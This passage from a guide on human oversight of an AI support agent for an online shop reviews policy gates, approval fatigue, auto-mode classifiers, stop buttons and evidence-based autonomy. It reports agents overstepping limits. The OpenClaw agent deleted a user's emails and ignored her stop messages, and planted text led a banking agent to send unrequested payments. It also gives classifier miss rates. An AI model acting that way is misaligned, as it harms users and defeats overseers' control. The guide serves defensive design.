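For CaMeL, Yu and colleagues cite losses of 3 to 32 points, depending on the model. The NOMOS losses for the retailer, travel and banking are small enough to be chance, but those in the other two rows are not. The main cause was a rule that let the agent act only on people, channels and links that the user had named. Ordinary Slack tasks often involve reading messages to find the right person or link, and the gate can't distinguish this from following a planted instruction. The online shop is closer to the retailer than to Slack, since customers ask about their own orders and refunds go back to a known card.

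At the retailer, the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. About half of the remaining violations involved two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. One of them governed where a refund may go. A shop should therefore write its most important rules by hand, or at least check that the compiler has produced them.

The banking tests also show why rules about single actions need a running total. The gate blocked payments to an attacker's unknown account, including a sum split into three instalments. But in one run where the user had only asked a question, planted text led the agent to send four payments of $10,000 to people the account holder had paid before. The gate allowed all four because each went to a permitted recipient.

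Some of the loss occurs because an agent that learns only that a call is forbidden may not find another way to finish the task. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent first wrote a plan, and a theorem prover checked it against the policy. A monitor then blocked any forbidden call, and the agent could consult the plan for a permitted next step. The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.6 on simulated retail tasks.

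| Protection | Tasks completed | Completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| Three other guardrails | 35.1% to 44.7% | 29.8% to 38.6% |
| Checked plan and monitor | 90.4% | 90.4% |

The design guarantees that there are no violations, because the monitor blocks exactly what the experiment counts as a violation. The rise in completed tasks was not guaranteed, and it suggests that a shop can recover much of the lost usefulness by telling the agent which steps remain open. The cost per task rose from $0.37 to $0.64 because the agent made a new plan at each turn of the conversation. People also spent a few hours preparing and checking the rules for each set of tasks.

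On long tasks with files and documents, the share of tasks that the same model completed fell from 30.2% without the method to 18.6% with it. But the model had broken a rule in more than half of the tasks it completed without the method, so the share completed within the rules rose from 11.6% to 18.6%.

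## Approval, interruption and override

Many of the shop's limits send a case to an employee, who is supposed to examine it and may refuse it. Makers of coding agents have data on how carefully people examine approval requests, because their products can make dozens of them a day.

### What approval prompts achieve

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission to act. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In November, Giri and Raina's *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (2026) reported that users of Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, had approved 97.1% of requests in a sample week of terminal sessions.

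A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all requests. Anthropic contrasts the 97% approval rate with users' responses to the plans Claude presents before starting work, 39% of which they reject. People evidently read the plans, though they may reject one because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous.

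Users' settings are a clearer sign of fatigue. In June 2026, almost half of the people using Claude Code in a terminal had written rules that let commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those users had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts turned off, compared with 13.4% in Kiro. The approval rates therefore cover only the requests that users still saw.

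Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. The testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

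| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so asking them to check everything it allowed would have added very little. They also became less careful during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is in line with the earlier research on inattention under automation.

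The testers worked in an artificial environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose, although they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic was also about to make auto mode the default, and it reports no false-positive rate for this test, in which a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The setting alone is unlikely to explain a 75-point gap, but 13.6% is a poor estimate for employees who handle their own company's money.

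Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes work, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier tasks.

The shop can test its own staff the way the vendor did, by occasionally adding a fake refund that breaks the rules to the approval queue and recording whether anyone stops it. It can also ask for approval less often and have each request cover more actions. An employee could approve a single proposal for the broken espresso machine that includes the refund, the return label and the message to the customer, and shows the photo. Code would then have to check that the agent's later requests match what the employee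 approved.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is now the mode in which new Claude Code sessions in a terminal start, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another. For each action, the software works through a series of checks, shown here in simplified form:

```
if a deny rule matches:                     block
if an ask rule matches:                     ask the user
if an allow rule matches,
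   or the tool can only read:               run
if it edits a file inside the project:      run
if stage_1(user messages, tool calls) = ok: run    # one-word answer
if stage_2(user messages, tool calls) = ok: run    # reasons first
otherwise:                                  block, and give Claude the reason
```

The first four checks are ordinary code. When a session enters auto mode, the software sets aside allow rules that would permit arbitrary commands, because those rules would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier. Edits inside the project skip the classifier because the user can review and reverse them with version control, which stores earlier versions of the code.

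Everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. Its first stage outputs a single word and is biased towards blocking. The model rereads the same material and reasons about it before deciding only if the first stage flags the action, so most actions need only the first stage.

The classifier does not receive Claude's prose or tool results. Anthropic removes the prose so that Claude cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. This avoids much of the problem with Cline's approval flag, where a single misleading text could corrupt both the action and the label. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier performed worse when the prose and tool results were included. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when given only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had clearly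 requested.

A shop would need different inputs for its second model. In Claude Code, the user's messages show what the user has authorised, but a customer cannot authorise a refund by asking for one. The shop's second model should instead see the proposed refund, the policy, and fields from the order record that customers and sellers cannot write to.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After 3 consecutive denials or 20 in a session, the software stops the model and prompts the user. If nobody is present, as in a scheduled script, it ends the process.

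In March, Anthropic published error rates for each stage. An action is "overeager" if Claude tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions allowed (52 real actions) | Attempts to send data out allowed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

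The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. What these rates mean in practice depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose there are 10 in every 10,000:

```
10 dangerous   × 17%   = about 2 run,  8 blocked
9,990 harmless × 0.4%  = about 40 blocked
```

Five out of six blocks are then false alarms, even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. This is tolerable because Claude usually needs only one more attempt after a false alarm. With the first stage alone, fewer than one dangerous action would run, but the software would block about 850 harmless ones.

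The 17% is uncertain, since a sample of 52 is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the user's request as consent to it. For instance, a user who said "clean up the PR" had asked for a tidier set of code changes but had not authorised overwriting the project's history.

### When the permission is ambiguous

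Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on this weakness. They wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. For each request, they listed the items the user had authorised Claude to change and placed similar items nearby that it should leave alone. In some requests they named the target, while in others they only hinted that something "could use attention". Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something.

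| Actions | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 edits to project files | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from the project edits, which never reach the classifier. Anthropic's reason for exempting them is weaker in this test because the project folders held records of running systems as well as code.

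The rest of the gap comes mainly from the choice of cases. Anthropic collected its 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so a person had already noticed each one. Ji and colleagues made the forbidden targets resemble the permitted ones. The classifier could not check who owned a job because it does not receive tool results, which contained that information. Ji and colleagues describe the two figures as measurements of different workloads, not as a contradiction.

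Another language model labeled the actions in this test, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Changing the six disputed labels would move the 81.0% by less than 1.5 points. The test covered auto mode as of April 2026. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, including whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether code is about to go to a public site. After these and similar changes, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks written by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

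The April version of the classifier improved overall results on ambiguous requests only slightly. Claude completed 29.7% of the tasks safely with no permission checks and 32.8% in auto mode. When the possible damage was greater, the classifier blocked a larger share of both unsafe and safe actions. Its false-negative rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but its false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Ji and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation in such cases instead of refusing.

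Kiro's approving model can allow an action, block it, or ask the user when it cannot decide. If it blocks something in three consecutive steps, Kiro returns the decision to the user. During a week of use inside Amazon, fixed rules settled about 70% of actions and the model handled the rest. About 2% of the actions sent to the model reached the user, and under 1% were blocked. That is roughly six questions per thousand actions overall, whereas Kiro had previously asked before 15.8% of tool calls, although the two samples cover different users. Giri and Raina give no false-negative rate, so the figures measure the drop in interruptions but not the tool's safety.

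The same kind of ambiguity arises when a customer with two open orders writes "cancel my order." Code can resolve much of it by confirming that an order belongs to the customer and requiring the model to ask which order the customer means whenever more than one fits.

### Judging an action by its effects

Some actions look harmless but cause damage when they run. A command to delete temporary files runs a script that the project defines, so the same command can delete leftovers in one project and source code in another. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that first runs each command in an isolated container with no network access. A second model reads a short report of what changed. If it approves, the changes stay. If not, the software restores the container to its earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

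Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly destroyed a file, each paired with a harmless task that had the same request and command.

| Check | Harmful tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's approving model, without the report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper's approving model, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
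| Caper's approving model, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, the model could avoid harm only by treating every command as suspicious. Predicted effects made it safer but no less suspicious, while observed effects let it distinguish most of the dangerous commands from their harmless counterparts. The auto mode row comes from running Claude Code's software with other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so it reflects auto mode's design more than the product people use. Neither benchmark that Wu and colleagues used includes an attacker who adapts to Caper.

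The shop cannot test a refund by paying it, but its code can calculate most of the effects beforehand. Alongside the $180 request, the code could show an employee or a second model that the order total was $180, that the shop has already refunded $90, and that the new payment would bring total refunds to $270. These facts are more useful than a summary written by the agent that requested the refund.

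### Whether a check honours permission

A guardrail, a model that checks an agent's actions before they run, can look safe even when it blocks too much. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests guardrails on pairs of cases that differ only in authorisation. For example, a refund may be permitted while an employee's delegated authority is active and forbidden once the shop has withdrawn it. A guardrail that always approves or always refuses gets half of these cases wrong.

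Many of the blocks happened because the software could not read the model's answer. In one run, the small model Qwen3.5-9B was asked for a structured explanation, and all 80 forbidden actions were blocked. The model had correctly refused only 22 of them, and the software blocked the other 58 by default. Only 10 of the 80 permitted actions went through. Forcing the output into a fixed schema raised that number to 71, and still no forbidden action got through. The shop's logs should therefore record "refused" and "no readable answer" separately, because they need different fixes.

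Jing and colleagues also combined reviewers' decisions on 1,215 access requests, allowing a request only if every reviewer allowed it. In the table, Safeguard is a model OpenAI released for applying written policies.

| Reviewers | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Permitted requests approved (of 767) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
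| Qwen3.5-9B, then Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, then Safeguard | 0 | 586 |

Adding the larger Qwen model to the smaller one removed 260 wrong approvals and 8 correct ones. Adding Safeguard to the larger model removed one wrong approval and 171 correct ones. If each wrongly refused request costs $5 in staff time, those 171 refusals cost $855. That is too much to pay to prevent one bad $180 refund, but it is worth paying to prevent a mistake that would expose every customer's address.

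Jing and colleagues recommend choosing a set of permitted requests in advance and checking that each one still succeeds after any change to the guardrail. The total number of successes may not reveal new refusals, because the new version may also accept requests that the old one refused. For the shop, the set might include a refund for a parcel that the carrier has recorded as lost.

### The OpenClaw case

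Approval happens before an action, so a person also needs a way to intervene while the agent is running. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions by chat. According to her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she told it to suggest what to delete and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software summarised older messages in the conversation to make room, and lost her instruction.

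The agent began clearing the inbox. One of its commands was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. Yue's screenshot shows that she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, told it at 6:01 not to do that, and told it to stop at 6:02 and 6:03. It carried on, and she had to run to the computer to end it. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue later called the incident a "rookie mistake". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent attempted to delete emails.

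The approval requirement existed only as text in the conversation, so nothing enforced it once the text was gone. Stopping the agent by chat was just as unreliable. OpenClaw's documentation page *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* explains that, by default, a message sent during a run guides the model at its next step, but certain set phrases make the software abort the run instead. An earlier version of the code, in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, listed only six single words, such as "stop" and "abort", and none of Yue's messages would have matched them. The current list has more than twenty phrases, including all three commands she typed.

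A longer list helps, but someone in a panic may still type something that is not on it. A button avoids this problem. Background processes remain a gap in OpenClaw, because the documented way to stop them is to ask the agent.

### Designing a stop

A reliable stop does not pass through the model. In the shop it could be a button on every employee's screen that runs code like this:

```
stop(scope, person):                  # one case, all refunds, or the whole agent
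    stopped.add(scope)                # every tool checks this before acting
    revoke_credentials(scope)         # the payment provider refuses the agent
    end_runs(scope)                   # includes helpers and background jobs
    cancel_wakeups(scope)             # no new run starts by itself
    for r in unfinished_refunds(scope):
        r.status = payment_provider.look_up(r)
    notify_staff(scope, person)
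```

The software should handle a stop before any other work. If the stop waits in the same queue as customers' messages, it will take longest when the agent is busiest. At one refund every ten seconds, a stop that takes three minutes to work lets 18 more refunds through. The payment tool should check the `stopped` list immediately before it sends money, because an employee may press the button after the software has approved a refund but before the tool has paid it.

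Revoking the agent's credentials, the keys that let it use other services, blocks actions that the list misses. A background job may have started before someone pressed the button and may never check the list, but it cannot pay anyone if the payment provider no longer accepts its key. The agent needs its own key, because if it shares one with the staff, revoking that key also stops employees from issuing refunds, and they will hesitate to press the button.

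After stopping a run, the shop also has to know which actions were completed. If the software ends a run just after requesting a $38 refund, its records may not show whether the payment went through. Sending the refund again could pay the customer twice, while assuming it went through could leave the customer with nothing. The code therefore checks each unfinished refund with the payment provider and marks it as paid, pending or never received. In the meantime, the simple fallback program can answer customers who write.

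Any employee should be able to stop the agent, since a mistaken stop only causes delay. Restarting the agent lets it pay refunds again, so the shop might allow only a manager to restart it, after reading the log and confirming that no refund has an unknown status. Neither the agent nor a new message from a customer should be able to lift the stop. Resumed cases should start with a new history built from the shop's records, because the old one may still contain whatever misled the model. If the shop never rehearses the procedure, it may discover during a real fraud that one tool doesn't check the list.

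### Undoing what the agent has done

Stopping an agent prevents further harm but reverses nothing. How much the shop can reverse depends on the action.

| What the agent did | What the shop can still do |
|---|---|
| Requested a refund that is not yet final | Cancel it |
| Paid a refund | Ask the customer to return the money, or accept the loss |
| Changed a delivery address | Restore the old one until the parcel leaves |
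| Closed a case | Reopen it |
| Sent a message | Send a correction, which may arrive too late |

The software can restore an old address only if it saved that address before the change. Saving the previous value every time takes almost no time or storage, and nobody has to foresee the mistake.

Undoing harmful changes should not depend on the agent either. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, a system that shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and relies on it to reverse any that were wrong. In 36 of the 102 tasks with a destructive tool, the agent never reversed anything, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm. On a broader set of tasks, harm was slightly more common with YoloFS than with no approval at all (21.2% compared with 19.7%), partly because reversing file changes cannot retrieve a password that has been sent. Restoring a container in Caper also cannot reverse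 anything that has already left it, so Wu and colleagues cut off the network while a command is on trial.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some AI systems to have a stop of this kind. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use it, to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The measures should be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two qualified people must separately confirm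 a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system, which it calls automation bias. It does not generally require a person to approve each action. Given the approval rates above, a company would probably struggle to show effective oversight if its only measure were an "approve" button that people press 97% of the time.

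These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. An agent that handles refunds for kettles is not normally high-risk, but the same shop would come under Article 14 if it used AI to screen job applicants or to judge whether customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments.

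## Assigning each decision and revising the assignment

The shop has rules, caps, approvals and a stop button available, but it still has to choose who makes each decision and which limits apply. Six questions cover most of what matters in making these choices.

| Question | What follows from the answer |
|---|---|
| Can someone write the right answer as a rule? | If so, code decides. If not, the model or a person does. |
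| Can the shop undo a mistake? | If so, the agent can act at once. If not, the action needs a delay or an approval. |
| Can the shop check the result cheaply? | If so, code checks every case. If not, staff check a sample. |
| Who can influence the inputs? | If that person gains from a wrong answer, the cap must hold even when they fool the model. |
| How soon must someone decide? | If staff can't answer in time, the shop needs a fallback that does little harm. |
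| What does a mistake cost? | The cost determines how tight the cap is and how many cases staff check. |

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes several of these questions in its list of eleven task characteristics. It recommends stricter controls on irreversible tasks, such as sending an email outside the company, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it. The list has no separate entry for who can influence the inputs, but a list for a support agent needs one because customers write much of what the agent reads.

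### The shop's decisions

The table applies the questions to the whole support agent. Any employee can also stop the agent, whichever row applies.

| Decision | Decider | Cap | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to write first | Code, when a parcel misses its date or stops moving | One message per event | The customer turns messages off. |
| What to ask | Model | Three questions, then a handover | The customer asks for a person. |
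| Which tool to use | Model | Only tools and orders that code allows for this customer | An employee takes over the chat. |
| Whether the request is in time | Code, from the delivery date | Thirty days | An employee grants an exception. |
| Whether the damage justifies a refund | Model up to $50, employee above | 20 automatic refunds an hour, $500 a day | An employee cancels within four hours. |
| How large the refund is | Model proposes, code checks | The price paid, less earlier refunds | An employee changes the amount. |
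| Whether a person must approve | Code; the model can only add cases | An alert if the queue grows too fast | A manager changes the limits. |
| Whether to cancel an order | Customer, when the model asks | One order per confirmation | An employee restores the order if stock remains. |
| Whether to change an address | Model up to $50 of goods, after code confirms identity; employee above | One change per order | An employee restores the old address before dispatch. |
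| How long to keep trying | Model | 15 calls or ten minutes a run | An employee ends the run. |
| When to hand over | Model, or code if the customer mentions an injury or a lawyer | Handing over never refuses a claim | An employee returns the case. |
| When to close a case | Model proposes, code checks the payment record | No closure while a payment is missing | A new message reopens the case. |

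The model has the most freedom in choosing which questions to ask and which tools to use, where a poor choice wastes a minute. It has less freedom in decisions that send money or goods out of the shop.

An employee assigned to make a decision may still just follow the agent's recommendation. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. An employee judging a cracked espresso machine should therefore see the photo and record a view before the screen shows the agent's recommendation.

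Deciding everything in advance can let more overreach through. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who wrote their own rules for an agent with people who approved its actions one by one. Among the first 94 valid participants, the rule writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach. The size of the gap is uncertain, with a margin of error running from about 10 to 40 points. Still, the shop should test its table on old cases, including some in which the agent went too far, before relying on it.

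### When the criteria conflict

Either the model or a person has to judge whether a hairline crack justifies a refund. The customer supplies the photo and benefits from a lenient judgment, and the shop rarely recovers money it has paid, which are reasons to have a person decide. But an employee's time may cost more than the mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly grants 3% of these refunds, and a check that catches every mistake costs $2. Checking then saves money only on refunds above about $67, where 3% of the amount exceeds $2. A limit of $50 is therefore reasonable for honest customers. Fraudsters could push the error rate far above 3%, so the hourly and daily caps have to limit that loss.

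Speed can conflict with caution too. A customer writes on Saturday evening that she has moved and wants her $180 espresso machine sent to a new address. The van leaves at six on Monday morning, but no employee starts before nine. Someone with a stolen password could send the same message and pass the identity check, and the shop could not get the machine back. The software can avoid choosing an address itself by asking the carrier to hold the parcel at the depot until an employee has reviewed the request. Scerri and colleagues used this kind of step to gain time, and a mistaken hold delays the delivery by a day. If the carrier can't hold parcels, the software should keep the original address, because a machine is easier to recover from the customer's old house than from a thief.

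### Six ways to change reliance on a model

The table is only a starting point, since the model may turn out better or worse than the shop expected. Samani and Atkeson list six ways a system can change how much it relies on a model, each of which requires something besides the model.

| Dimension | What the system decides | What the software must have | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Whether the model or another source does the job | Another source | Staff judge cracks instead of the model. |
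| Influence | How much weight the model's output gets | Other information to combine with it | Code weighs the carrier's damage report alongside the model's reading of the photo. |
| Invocation | When to ask the model | A way to continue without a new answer | A fixed template answers simple tracking questions. |
| Oversight | Whether to check the output before using it | A way to check it | An employee examines the refund first. |
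| Persistence | Whether an output already in use stays in use | A way to continue without it | Code drops a planned follow-up once the parcel arrives. |
| Latitude | Which options the model may choose from | Enforcement that does not depend on the model | The payment tool rejects amounts above the limit. |

A shop with no staff at weekends can't move a judgement from the model to an employee then, even if the model has handled it poorly. It can still lower the refund limit, because code enforces the limit.

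Some early experiments suggest that adjusting reliance is useful. In one that Samani and Atkeson review, a search program called BORA queried a language model for suggestions only when its own search stalled, and did so sooner if earlier suggestions had helped. It found values up to 67% better than a version that relied on the model alone. In another, a Sudoku-solving program that adjusted how often it checked proposed moves made fewer checks and was almost as accurate as when it checked every move.

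To measure a model's reliability, the shop has to separate the model's work from that of the surrounding software. Samani and Atkeson illustrate this with a 2023 experiment from *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, by Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati. GPT-4, now long out of date, had to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks in a puzzle called Blocksworld.

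| Set-up | Valid plans out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's first plan | 40 |
| GPT-4 revises, with GPT-4 as the judge | 55 |
| GPT-4 revises, with an outside validator as the judge | 88 |

The validator is an ordinary program that tests a plan against the rules of the puzzle. The 40 measures GPT-4 as a planner, and the 88 measures the whole system, so it would be a mistake to credit GPT-4 with the 88. A shop makes the same mistake if it records only the refunds it finally pays, because staff and code have already removed some of the model's errors. It should record each request as the model wrote it.

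As a judge, GPT-4 accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected 1 of the 55 valid ones, so its checks would have stopped only seven invalid plans per hundred plans. This count overstates how often it accepted invalid plans, because Valmeekam and colleagues counted only the final plans, and revision stopped as soon as the judge approved one. Every wrong approval was counted, but many correct rejections were left out because they led to a new plan. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a much lower rate on Blocksworld, where the judge accepted 64 of 345 invalid plans (19%). On a disguised version of the puzzle, it accepted only 2 of 397 invalid plans but rejected 100 of 103 valid ones. A judge's error rates can therefore vary greatly with the material, so the shop has to test a second model on the shop's refunds.

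### Widening authority with evidence

Suppose the shop wants its agent to pay refunds between $50 and $200 without approval. It can begin with what *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) calls shadow mode, in which the agent proposes and an employee decides. If the software hides the proposal until the employee has decided, comparing the proposal with the decision is a fair test of the agent. Suppose that after 300 cases, staff have found no error by the agent.

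That doesn't mean the error rate is zero. If the model errs at a rate e, independently each time, the chance of n correct refunds in a row is (1 − e)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − e)^300 = 0.05
e = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%
```

If the true error rate were higher than 1%, a record of 300 cases without an error would be less than 5% likely. Shorter records leave much higher error rates possible. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which describes a program that controls agents' commands, calculates that after ten clean approvals the error rate could still be as high as 25.9%. By the same standard, ruling out an error rate of 5% takes 59 clean cases, 2% takes 149 and 0.5% takes 598.

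Whether 1% is low enough depends on money. If a wrong refund costs the shop $150 on average and a check costs $2, checking everything pays only when the error rate exceeds 2/150, or 1.33%. For the next 1,000 refunds, even if the rate is as high as the bound allows, the expected costs are:

```
check all:     1,000 × $2                    = $2,000
check none:    1,000 × 1% × $150             = $1,500
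check 10%:     100 × $2 + 900 × 1% × $150    = $1,550
```

Checking every refund now costs more than it saves. Random checks are worth the extra $50 over no checks, because without them the shop wouldn't notice if the model got worse. If the error rate later rose to 5%, staff would find the first error after 20 checks on average, or about 200 refunds. Staff should make these checks during the four-hour delay.

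The sample must be random, because customers or the model may otherwise behave differently in the cases that staff are likely to check. The shop can still check large refunds more often if it weights the errors it finds to correct for this. If it checks half of the large refunds and a tenth of the small ones, it counts each error in a large refund as two and each error in a small refund as ten.

The calculation can also mislead if a shop restarts the count after every error, because almost any agent will eventually produce 300 clean refunds in a row by luck. The bound holds only if the number of cases is fixed in advance. If staff find one error, the shop should keep it in the record, and would then need 473 cases in all to support the same 1% bound.

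Inattentive staff also produce clean records. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), which proposes promoting agents when people correct them less often, acknowledges that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. If employees catch only half of all errors, the true error rate could be up to 2% even after 300 clean checks. If they catch 13.6%, as testers did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the true rate could be 7.3%, which would cost the shop about $11 a refund. Careless checks would still not be worth $2 each, but the shop should improve them and test the staff with fake refunds before it gives the agent more authority.

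For the same reason, the software shouldn't raise a limit just because an employee keeps approving requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that time pressure and other factors affect how closely people look at a request, and they warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

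Capping each refund does not cap the total, either. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* calculates that at an error rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions have a 99.3% chance of including at least one failure. Its design never lets some kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to credentials, run unattended, however long the clean record. The shop might treat changes to its own payment settings the same way.

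### When old evidence stops counting

The bound applies to one model handling one stream of cases. After a model update, the 300 refunds are evidence about a system the shop no longer runs. The sample can also become unrepresentative if the customers change, or if the shop starts selling glassware and the model sees kinds of damage that were not in the sample. An attack undermines the bound more severely, because a low average error rate doesn't limit what a fraudster can gain by repeating one successful wording.

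In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) therefore separate the authority an agent has earned from a ceiling on that authority, arguing that a system that rewards performance also needs "a bound that no performance can move". Evidence can raise the shop's automatic limit from $50 to $200 but no further, and the daily cap stays in force. Only a manager can change the $200 maximum or the daily cap.

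They also list changes that may make an old permission out of date: a new model, new instructions or memory, a new tool, a new helper agent, or a move to a more consequential phase of the work. The phase can matter even if the software stays the same, because drafting 300 good replies doesn't show that an agent can be trusted to send them.

Tests before deployment can replace some of the lost evidence. *Soei* (2026) proposes replaying a fixed set of tasks after a change and automatically lowering an agent's autonomy if its results get worse. The shop could run a new model on stored refund cases before deploying it. However, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that simulated share trading may show that a strategy obeys its limits but not how it performs in a real market. Stored refund cases likewise can't show how customers will behave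 once they learn that the shop pays $200 refunds automatically.

The same work suggests that authority may fall faster than it rises, with a waiting period to stop it from switching back and forth. The shop's version might be:

```
if the model, its instructions, its tools or the product range changes:
    limit = $50; start a new record
if a random check finds an error:
    check every refund for the next 100
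    if more than 2 of them are wrong: limit = $50; start a new record
    else: return to random checks
```

The 100 extra checks cost about $200. An agent with an error rate of 1% has a 92% chance of keeping its authority, while one whose rate has risen to 5% has a 12% chance. Attacks need a faster response, so the system should alert staff to a sudden rise in refunds without waiting for a sample.

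Someone has to remember why each limit is where it is. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, recommends keeping a register of what the team has delegated, how much autonomy the agent has, why, and how it has performed. It also warns that pressure to produce more leads teams to delegate more, so lowering an agent's autonomy should be routine and carry no stigma. The shop could add the model version and the date of the last change to each row of its table.

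### How people grant autonomy in practice

Few people follow such a procedure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how habits in Claude Code change with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between one user message and the next.)

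Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but extra vigilance isn't needed to explain part of the rise. Someone who approves every action can refuse at the prompt, so they have less reason to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. The sample covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from the others from the start.

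In *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of real coding sessions, users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they worked with the agent. They corrected or objected to the agent's finished work much more often, after about 46% of prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification much less often than in Anthropic's data, so Anthropic's figures may not describe coding agents in general.

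*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model classified the decisions in these sessions and attributed to the user about 70% of those about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took about five actions per prompt from a novice at the task and about twelve per prompt from an expert, and the difference persisted within each kind of work. Experts may delegate more because they can specify the result and recognise a wrong one, which suggests that the shop should have its most experienced staff supervise the agent where its permissions are widest.

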